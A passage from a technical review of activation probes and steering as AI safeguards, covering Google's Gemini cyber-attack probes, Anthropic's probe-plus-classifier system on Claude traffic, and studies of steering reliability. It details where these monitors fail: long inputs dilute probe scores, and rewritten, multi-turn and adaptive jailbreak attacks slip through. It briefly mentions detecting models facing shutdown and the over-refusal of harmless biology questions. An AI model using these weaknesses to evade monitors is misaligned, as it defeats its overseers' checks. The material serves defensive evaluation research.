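Davaripour's study used the strictest split, with different families of scenarios for training, validation and the final test. Its detector caught 19 of 20 validation scenarios in which the model itself faced shutdown, but only 34 of 48 in the final test. When another process faced shutdown, detection improved slightly, from 15 of 20 in validation to 38 of 48 in the final test.

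## Google's probes for Gemini and the failure on long inputs

A gate can do well on prompts that resemble its training data and still fail on the inputs that real users send. Some of the most detailed public evidence on this comes from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. These probes don't detect instruction priority, certainty or register, but they are relevant because Google reports deploying such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, and because the researchers give separate error rates for each way the test inputs differed from the training data. All of these rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

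Google has a reason to screen such requests. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind states that the model reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyber attacks, though not the critical level, and that the company will continue to deploy safeguards. Screening is difficult because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers ask similar questions.

The probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They score only the user's input, not the model's answer.

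### Separate data for training, thresholds and testing

The team trained the probes on 3,175 prompts, almost all of them short, and used other short prompts to choose each probe's threshold. The test also included several kinds of input that were not used in either step.

| Kind of input | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
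| Harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Long inputs with an attack request | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Rewritten attack requests | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one of the three columns. The ordinary short requests used for training came from one Google product and the rest from another, and the team chose thresholds on requests unrelated to coding but tested them only on coding requests. Choosing thresholds on the test data would have concealed errors that a developer would discover only after launch.

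The ordinary long inputs average more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code, while the short attacks have fewer than 10,000.

To choose a threshold, the team minimised a weighted average of the error rates e:

overall error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to each kind of missed attack, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counts as much as ten extra points of one kind of missed attack. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so even a false positive rate of 0.7% would flag about 7,000 of every million. They consider it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally.

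### How averaging hides an attack

The simplest probe in the comparison computes a score for each token and averages the scores over the whole input:

f = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the activation of token j and n is the number of tokens. This probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

For example, suppose an attack request has 100 tokens, of which 20 score 9 and the other 80 score −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above 0. The average is (20 × 9 − 80) / 100 = 1, so the probe flags the request. Now suppose added code brings the input to 900,000 tokens, and every added token scores −1. The average is now (180 − 899,980) / 900,000 = −0.9998. A harmless input with only −1 scores would average −1, so the attack changes the result by only 0.0002. The average score of real code varies far more than that from one input to the next, so moving the threshold wouldn't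 help.

### Other ways to combine the token scores

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier proposed a moving average, which depends mostly on the last few tokens. If sⱼ is the score of token j, the probe computes

mⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5mⱼ₋₁

and uses the highest value of m anywhere in the input. In the example, m rises close to 9 if the 20 telling tokens are next to each other, however much code surrounds them. But one stray token with a score of 9 in harmless code already raises m from −1 to 4.

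An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token. A small neural network first turns each activation h into a shorter list y, so the probe as a whole is no longer linear. Each of several heads then has two learned vectors, q for the weights and v for the scores, and the probe adds up the heads' results:

f = Σ over heads [ Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) ]

If a head gives each telling token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 telling tokens in the 100-token request get 97% of the total weight. In the 900,000-token input, they get 0.3%, and the signal disappears again. In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention probes raised no false alarms on ordinary long inputs and missed 87.88% of long attacks. This contradicts their statement that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

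Their MultiMax probe therefore takes only the highest-scoring token for each head:

f = Σ over heads maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)

Extra code can't dilute this score, but each added token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 100-token request has a 0.01% chance of setting off an alarm, while a harmless 900,000-token input has a 59% chance.

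The last design combines attention with a short window. For each group of 10 consecutive tokens, it computes

v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t

where a is the attention weight, and it uses the highest v̄ in the input. With equal weights, a stray token that scores 9 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of 0, while ten telling tokens in a row give 9. The idea of taking the highest rolling average comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who used it on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

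The table gives false positive rates on two kinds of harmless input and miss rates on two kinds of attack. The harmless conversations discuss security over several turns without becoming malicious.

| Detector | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 8.20% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.55% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
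| Attention | 0.0% | 3.28% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax | 7.76% | 3.28% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.14% | 9.84% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 1.23% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.17% | 4.92% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The moving-average probe flagged 75.41% of the conversations, probably more because of how the team trained it than because it takes a maximum. Its weights come from the linear probe that averages, and training that probe only requires harmless text to have a low average score, so individual harmless tokens can still score high. When the team switched an attention probe to the MultiMax rule after training, it flagged 70.49% of the same conversations, while probes trained with that rule flagged 3.28% and 9.84%.

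The false alarms on long inputs also depend on the threshold, which the team chose using only short inputs. A probe that takes a maximum over 900,000 tokens needs a higher threshold than one that takes it over 100. When the researchers reduced the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, which favours higher thresholds, the MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 23.40% of ordinary long inputs instead of 82.14%, and still missed only 0.87% of long attacks. Setting the threshold on a few hundred long inputs might have made some of the rejected designs usable. The published error rates aren't enough to tell, but AUROCs for the long inputs would have helped.

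Long inputs are a problem for language models as well as probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team prompted to classify requests, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) examines this kind of failure in safety guardrails and tests ways to fix it without further training.

### The selected probe and the cost of training on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for their further experiments. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 1.23% of ordinary long ones, and it missed 3.03% of long attacks, although it had not been trained on any long inputs. Because they chose the probe after seeing the test results, its true error rates may be slightly higher.

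Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the processors used for training, so software must keep moving them in and out. A company might accept this cost for a single probe, but it is prohibitive for a team that trains thousands of probes to compare designs, as this one did. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at variants of MultiMax. Its final design performed about as well as the selected probe, although the search had used some long inputs to score candidates.

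A probe's performance also depends on its seed, the random numbers its training starts from. For each design, the team trained 100 probes with different seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on the data used for choosing thresholds. This lowered the overall test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.1 points for the selected design. The design mattered much more than the seed. With a typical seed, the overall error was 6.4% for the averaging linear probe and 2.7% for rolling attention.

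The team often had no way to identify the best seeds. One of the 100 ordinary attention probes had an overall test error of 1.8%, but the selection procedure chose one with 3.5%. The selection data contained no long inputs, which may be why it predicted performance on the full test poorly.

The best probes appear to come close to the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers write that a version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but their main results don't support this. That version has an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall figures are hard to check, because applying the stated weights to the published rates gives about 3.1% for Flash.

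### Sending doubtful inputs to a language model

The team also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, where Flash classifies only the inputs that score between the probe's two thresholds.

To find good pairs of thresholds, the team starts with a system that sends every input to Flash. It then ranks the inputs by probe score and reassigns them to the probe from either end of the ranking, always choosing the step that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

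The best cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. It called Flash on 8% of inputs according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. A cascade can also match Flash's accuracy at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the team found the best thresholds by trying many on the test data, and the confidence intervals of most settings overlap. The saving is too large for these problems to explain, but they may explain the improvement in accuracy.

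### Which pooling rule suits other signals

The best way to combine token scores should depend on how the signal is spread through the text. Formal language usually appears throughout an answer, so averaging the scores should lose little of the signal. A planted command in a long document is more like an attack request hidden in code, and averaging could easily miss it.

False statements in long answers may be similarly sparse. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways to detect them in answers from three models at two maximum lengths. Taking the maximum of each learned feature over all tokens gave the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, it beat probes that read a single fixed position by 0.07 to 0.22. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a baseline for detecting whether a model complies with the instruction hierarchy.

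Taking a maximum isn't always better. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), it worked best for detecting social and governance topics, but using the last token worked best for environmental ones. Sadeghi and Becker found that taking the maximum lowered AUROC in all six of their combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. They fitted each direction to the last token but used it to score every token, so the drop may come from the same mismatch between training and use that hurt Google's moving-average probe.

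The advantage of rolling attention also seems to depend on the change in input length between training and testing. Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, where the training and test examples came from the same source. The ordinary attention probe did at least as well there as the rolling version, and its median AUROC was about 0.03 higher than logistic regression's.

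### Attacks that still get through

No detector was best on every kind of input. The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 13.51% for Flash. AlphaEvolve's final design had the lowest false-alarm rate on ordinary short requests, at 0.1%, but missed 11.28% of known jailbreaks.

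Some of these comparisons rest on few examples. The published rates for harmless conversations are all consistent with a test set of only 61. If that is the size, the selected probe flagged seven of them, and its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 22%. The researchers' error bars for probes don't include this uncertainty, because they measure only how much the result would change with another 100 seeds. The error bars are still wide, and the team found no significant difference between its three best probes.

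The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attack requests, while Flash missed 20.65%. A separate check confirmed that these requests still led to harmful answers. The moving-average probe missed only 14.15%, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. With the lower weight on missed attacks, the selected probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short requests but missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

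## Anthropic's probe on live Claude traffic

Google's probes score only what the user sends. Anthropic's probe also scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it, so software can stop an answer that becomes dangerous halfway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the full system, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system blocks such answers, whereas CAST steers them. The paper also shows how a purely linear probe performs on a large company's real traffic.

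### From two classifiers to a probe

Anthropic's first version, from 2025, used a "constitution", a list of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic generated example conversations from these rules and trained two language models on them, one to check users' requests and one to check Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two models blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

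Some answers look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two models with one "exchange classifier" that judges question and answer together. This used 50% more compute. To reduce that, they had a smaller model screen the traffic first and pass on only the roughly 10% it flagged. The smaller model still had to process everything, and it accounted for about 77% of this system's compute.

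The final system replaces the smaller model with a probe:

1. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes an exchange, the probe computes a score at each token from the activations of all layers.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.
3. The software combines the two scores, z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier), and blocks the answer if z is too high.

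These are the scores before σ converts them into probabilities. If the probe outputs 3 and the classifier outputs −5, z is −0.6, which is below a threshold of 0, so the answer continues.

The probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, needs about 8 billion operations to process one token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

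### One label for a whole exchange

Each training example has a single label for whether the exchange as a whole contains harmful content. But the probe has to classify an answer before it is finished, and most of a harmful exchange may be harmless.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 90 tokens, but only one later becomes harmful. If training applies the exchange's label to every token, the shared tokens are labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The training loss on them is −ln p − ln(1 − p), where p is the probe's predicted probability of harm, and it is lowest at p = 0.5. The probe therefore learns to predict a 50% chance of harm on the shared tokens, even though they contain nothing harmful.

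Cunningham and colleagues made two changes, the first of which was to average the scores of the last 16 tokens before computing the loss. This keeps a single high-scoring token from being mistaken for an attack, as does the window in Google's rolling attention probe.

Second, they gave each position in the exchange a weight that grows with its averaged score z̄:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ⱼ)

The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the losses at each position. Suppose the probe gives an averaged score of −4 at 90 positions and 3 at the other 10. The 90 low-scoring positions together then have less than 1% of the total weight. The table shows the resulting loss for each possible label.

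| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 0.32 | 3.02 |

With equal weights, training penalises the probe heavily for correctly scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. With the new weights, that penalty nearly disappears, and the penalty for a confident false alarm becomes about nine times as large. These changes suit a system in which one alarm can end the answer. The probe can't avoid the loss by scoring every position at −4, because the weights would then be equal and a harmful exchange would have a loss of about 4.

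McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe also gives more weight to the most suspicious tokens, but it combines them into one score for the whole text, whereas Anthropic's probe has to produce a usable score throughout the answer.

### What each choice contributed

The team tested its probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get Claude to reveal dangerous information. None of these people had contributed training examples. The team set each detector's threshold so that the detector would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it.

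Probes trained without either change let through the most attacks. Each change alone reduced that number, and using both reduced it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. A probe on all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and using fewer layers always raised the rate.

The team also tried training on the highest score so far in the exchange, which resembles Google's MultiMax rule, but this did worse than the weighted loss. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such training can be difficult because each example adjusts the probe through only one token.

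In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. This mismatch between training and use is smaller than in Google's moving-average probe, because Anthropic's probe learned in training to score short stretches of text.

Training on more than about a quarter of the available examples didn't improve the probe. The team recomputed the activations during training because moving stored ones in and out of memory took far longer. They could also train many versions of the probe on the same activations, so comparing designs took little extra compute.

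The finished probe beat an external classifier about a third the size of Haiku 4.5, and nearly matched the one based on Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. These results are weak evidence for that, because the attacks may have come from tests of the earlier systems, which had no probe. In that case, the attackers had practised only against external classifiers. The team also cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so the comparison leaves out long inputs, where Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs fail.

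### Why two detectors work better than one

Combining two detectors helps most when they miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the Haiku classifier's ranking of attack attempts correlated less with the probe's ranking than with the smaller external classifier's. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while adding the smaller classifier to Haiku helped only modestly.

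This suggests that activations contain useful information that a separate model doesn't extract from the text. However, both external classifiers are language models trained on the same kind of data, so another external classifier with a different design might also have made different mistakes. The probe was also more accurate than the smaller classifier, so combining it with Haiku would work better even if its mistakes overlapped with Haiku's as much as the smaller classifier's did.

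The researchers chose the weights for each pair of detectors by minimising successful attacks on the test set, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. This probably matters little for the pairing of the probe with Haiku, since equal weights worked almost as well.

### A month of traffic in shadow

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, new software processes real requests and records what it would have done, but its decisions don't affect users. This lets developers measure how often a safeguard would interrupt ordinary work before they turn it on.

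The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. The second stage would therefore have cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges. This many false alarms is acceptable because each one usually adds only some computation.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. It may include some real attempts to get help with weapons, so the false positive rate could be lower than 0.05%. The miss rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many such attempts the traffic contained. A shadow run also can't show how people respond to a refusal. Ordinary users might reword a harmless question and try again, while attackers could use refusals to work out what the system detects.

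The table compares the four systems the team built. Costs are relative to the first system, and the last two columns come from the human testing described below.

| System | Cost | Traffic refused | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
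| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The reduction in cost is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's refusal rate of 0.38%, but the team's own version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%. The two-stage system without a probe also had a lower refusal rate than the one with a probe, although these rates may not be strictly comparable because the systems guarded different models.

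The paper also reports that a cascade beat the Haiku classifier on the test data with a hundredth of the compute. The saving on real traffic would be smaller. If the second stage processes 5.5% of exchanges and these are of average length, the system uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to send everything to Haiku.

### 1,736 hours of attacks

To test the final system, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for getting Claude to answer eight questions about weapons. A language model graded the answers against a list of details that an unguarded model had provided. The team counted an attack as revealing a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the eight questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

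Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that worked on all eight questions. The rate of serious weaknesses was 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest of the four systems.

One discovery is too few to show that the probe made the system more secure, though the evidence that it saved money is much stronger. At the rate found for the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 weaknesses on average, with a 48% chance of revealing one or none. Even at the first system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The tests also differed in other ways, because the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two-stage systems.

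Anthropic also designed the tests, paid the testers and reported the results. The paper thanks the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but doesn't give their findings. It does report that experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, broke the probe-free two-stage system on all the questions. A reward programme can therefore miss attacks that a determined expert would find.

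### False alarms on harmless science

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, although the size of the difference isn't reported. The overall refusal rate can be low even when the rate for scientific requests is much higher. Suppose a system refuses 500 of a million requests, an overall rate of 0.05%. If 1% of the requests are about biology or chemistry and all the refusals fall on them, the system refuses 5% of those requests. The second stage should correct many of the probe's mistakes, but the probe still contributes slightly more than half of the final score.

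The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a later model, also flagged harmless biology questions. When they flag a biology question, the software passes it to another Claude model instead of refusing it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which reduced these transfers by about 85% in tests. Anthropic expects some false positives to remain. The article doesn't specify whether a probe caused any of the false positives.

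### Probes in later Claude models

Anthropic has since used the same design against cyber attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language model. The outputs of the probe and the language model together determine whether an exchange is blocked. The training data emphasises long tasks in which Claude works as an agent. Security professionals can apply for an exemption, which reduces the harm from false alarms without changing the detector.

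Three companies under contract to Anthropic tested these safeguards on an earlier version of the model. One completed a single task in about 100 hours, using a prompt written for that task, and the other two completed none. Anthropic also uses linear probes to find samples of traffic about software vulnerabilities, so it can check how often its safeguards block legitimate work.

It's less clear whether probes still guard against chemical and biological weapons. The Opus 5 system card lists "real-time classifier guards" for this purpose. In its summaries of newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) calls the safeguards "automated filters". Either term could describe a system with or without a probe.

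A detector also can't protect a model if it isn't switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were inactive on contractors' conversations for 11 months. Cunningham and colleagues had a related problem during development, when bugs in the surrounding software let attacks through, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

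## How often steering works, fails or backfires

Anthropic's system blocks dangerous answers outright, and blocking works the same way whatever the answer contains. A steering vector has to change what the model writes, and its effect can vary from one input to another. Several studies have tested steering on dozens of behaviours and recorded its effect on individual inputs.

### How an average can hide failures

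These studies mostly use questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. They measure the model's preference as

m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

where the scores are those the model gives to possible next tokens. The model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour whenever m is above 0. Suppose a steering vector has these effects on ten questions:

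| Number of questions | m before | m after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −5 | −2 | +3 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The model showed the behaviour on four questions before steering and on none afterwards, even though the average change, +1.2, was in the intended direction.

### Measuring the effect on each input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured steering input by input on 40 datasets, most of which test a model's personality or attitudes. For each dataset, they used the difference of class means as the vector and added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they fitted a straight line to m against strength and called its slope the input's steerability. If m rises steadily from −2 at the lowest strength to 4 at the highest, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector steers the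 model the wrong way on that input.

On several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes, meaning the vector pushed them the wrong way. A vector with no systematic effect would do the same, so a share near 50% may just mean that the vector is useless. But on some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one of them below zero, which suggests that the vector had real but opposite effects on two kinds of input.

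The answer format explains part of this variation. The researchers balanced the training data so that "A" and "B" marked the behaviour equally often, but many vectors still worked better when one particular letter marked it, and that letter differed between datasets. Open-ended answers have no such letters, so some of the unreliability may come from the test format. On some datasets, though, most of the variation remained unexplained.

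Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts usually stayed easy to steer, although the effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation between a dataset's steerability with the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. The questions came from the same datasets, so this tested new instructions rather than new subjects.

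Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the correlation was weak. This result is inconvenient for developers, who often want steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

Both models are now old, but the datasets that were more steerable in one tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and the training examples than on the model.

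### Checking a vector before using it

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts make steering more reliable. They tried seven types of prompt on Llama-2-7B and 36 of these datasets. The types differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction about the behaviour, and five worked examples. All seven raised m on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of all inputs still moved the wrong way, with shares from 3% to 50% on individual datasets. The prompt types produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but these vectors worked about equally well.

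Agreement among the training examples predicted success better. Each pair of examples gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so neither pair closely follows the direction of the steering vector.

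Steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way on datasets with higher average cosines. It also worked better when the two kinds of example were far apart along the vector relative to the spread within each kind.

Collecting more examples doesn't fix poor agreement. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets, with a cosine above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. This slightly overstates the stability, because the 150 pairs were among the 500. A vector can be stable without being useful. If the differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of 0.2 with the true mean, the average of 150 of them will still have a cosine of about 0.93 with that mean.

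Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such checks more widely, on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and compute four measures, and the other half to measure steerability. The measures were:

- Signal-to-noise ratio: the squared length of the steering vector, divided by the total variance within the two classes.
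- Agreement: the average cosine between the training differences and the vector.
- Manifold capacity: a measure of how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two classes separable.
- Intrinsic dimension: roughly, the number of dimensions along which the training differences vary.

The table shows each measure's correlation with steerability across datasets and layers.

| Measure | Range over the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
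|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The signal-to-noise ratio still predicts which behaviours are steerable after controlling for layer. This control is needed because a measure could look useful merely by being higher in the middle layers, where steering often works best. The ratio also predicts which layer to steer after controlling for dataset, although the rank correlation is then only 0.56.

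Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations with a known true direction for the behaviour. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. It had only a weak relation to the number of other features active at the same time. This supports the idea that steering fails when the examples don't reveal the right direction, assuming real models have such a direction.

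The correlation with steerability may partly reflect vector length. Steerability is the change in m per unit of strength, so a longer vector gives a larger push unless researchers first scale all vectors to the same length. The signal-to-noise ratio also rises with length. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would show whether length contributes to the correlation. The share of inputs that move the wrong way should depend less on length, so Braun and colleagues' finding that agreement also predicts this share is important support for a link that length alone doesn't explain.

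Steering is fairly dependable when the training differences agree, at least on multiple-choice questions like those in the training data. A developer can check for agreement in advance by running the model on a few hundred labelled pairs. None of these studies gives a universal cut-off, so the developer would have to compare the result with those for behaviours already steered in the same model. A good result also doesn't guarantee fluent text or a useful change. For example, steering Gemma 3's confidence greatly changed how often it abstained but hardly improved its choice of which questions to abstain on.

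### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

Even a reliable steering vector may work less well than a sentence in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. The 500 concepts for each layer tested came from automatically written labels for sparse autoencoder features.

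A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

The table also shows how well the methods detected the concepts in text. LoReFT is an adapter that edits activations rather than weights. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

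| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but only on the smaller model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of means scored 0.24 on both. If this trend continues, simple steering vectors will fall further behind prompting as models improve.

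AxBench's task favours prompting, because a concept is easy to describe in a prompt and nobody in the conversations tells the model to ignore the prompt. AxBench therefore doesn't show that prompting would still work better than steering when users try to override the prompt, as they easily did with Llama-3.1-8B.

Sparse autoencoders ranked higher in a later study, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), but prompting still came first. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features had done badly before partly because their labels were poor. They matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. On Gemma-2-9B, features chosen this way scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA for several of the 11 forums tested.

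However, the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new labels seem easier, because prompting also scored higher with them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that these features would match a LoRA trained on the same concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### When a probe does better than the model

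In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but it steered less than half as well. The instruction-priority probe also steered poorly, despite a balanced accuracy of 0.97. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) studied a related gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model answers.

Researchers gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches, which listed the coordinates and sizes of lines, circles and other shapes. The task was to identify the constraint between two shapes, such as "parallel" or "tangent", from eight options. Linear probes had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the eight options) of 0.683 to 0.725, while the models' own answers scored 0.028 to 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences for particular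 answers raised the models' scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

Much of the probes' success could come from their labelled training, so this gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the models knew the answers but failed to use them. The probes learned from thousands of labelled pairs, while the models were given no examples. Decision trees trained on the sketches' raw numbers scored about 0.70 without any language model, and probes on untrained models scored 0.48 to 0.55.

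The team then tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding the difference between the class means to their activations. At the highest strength, at most 7.0% of answers changed as intended, compared with up to 8.2% for random directions. They didn't scale the strengths to the typical length of each model's activations, so some of the edits may have been too weak.

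A LoRA trained on just 400 pairs worked far better, raising the same three models' scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. So an adapter can succeed where a simple vector fails, though it may have learned new features instead of using existing ones. Probes trained on the same 400 pairs scored 0.611–0.627, so a developer who only needs to identify the constraint could use a probe without changing the model's answers.

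### Steering and detection on new data

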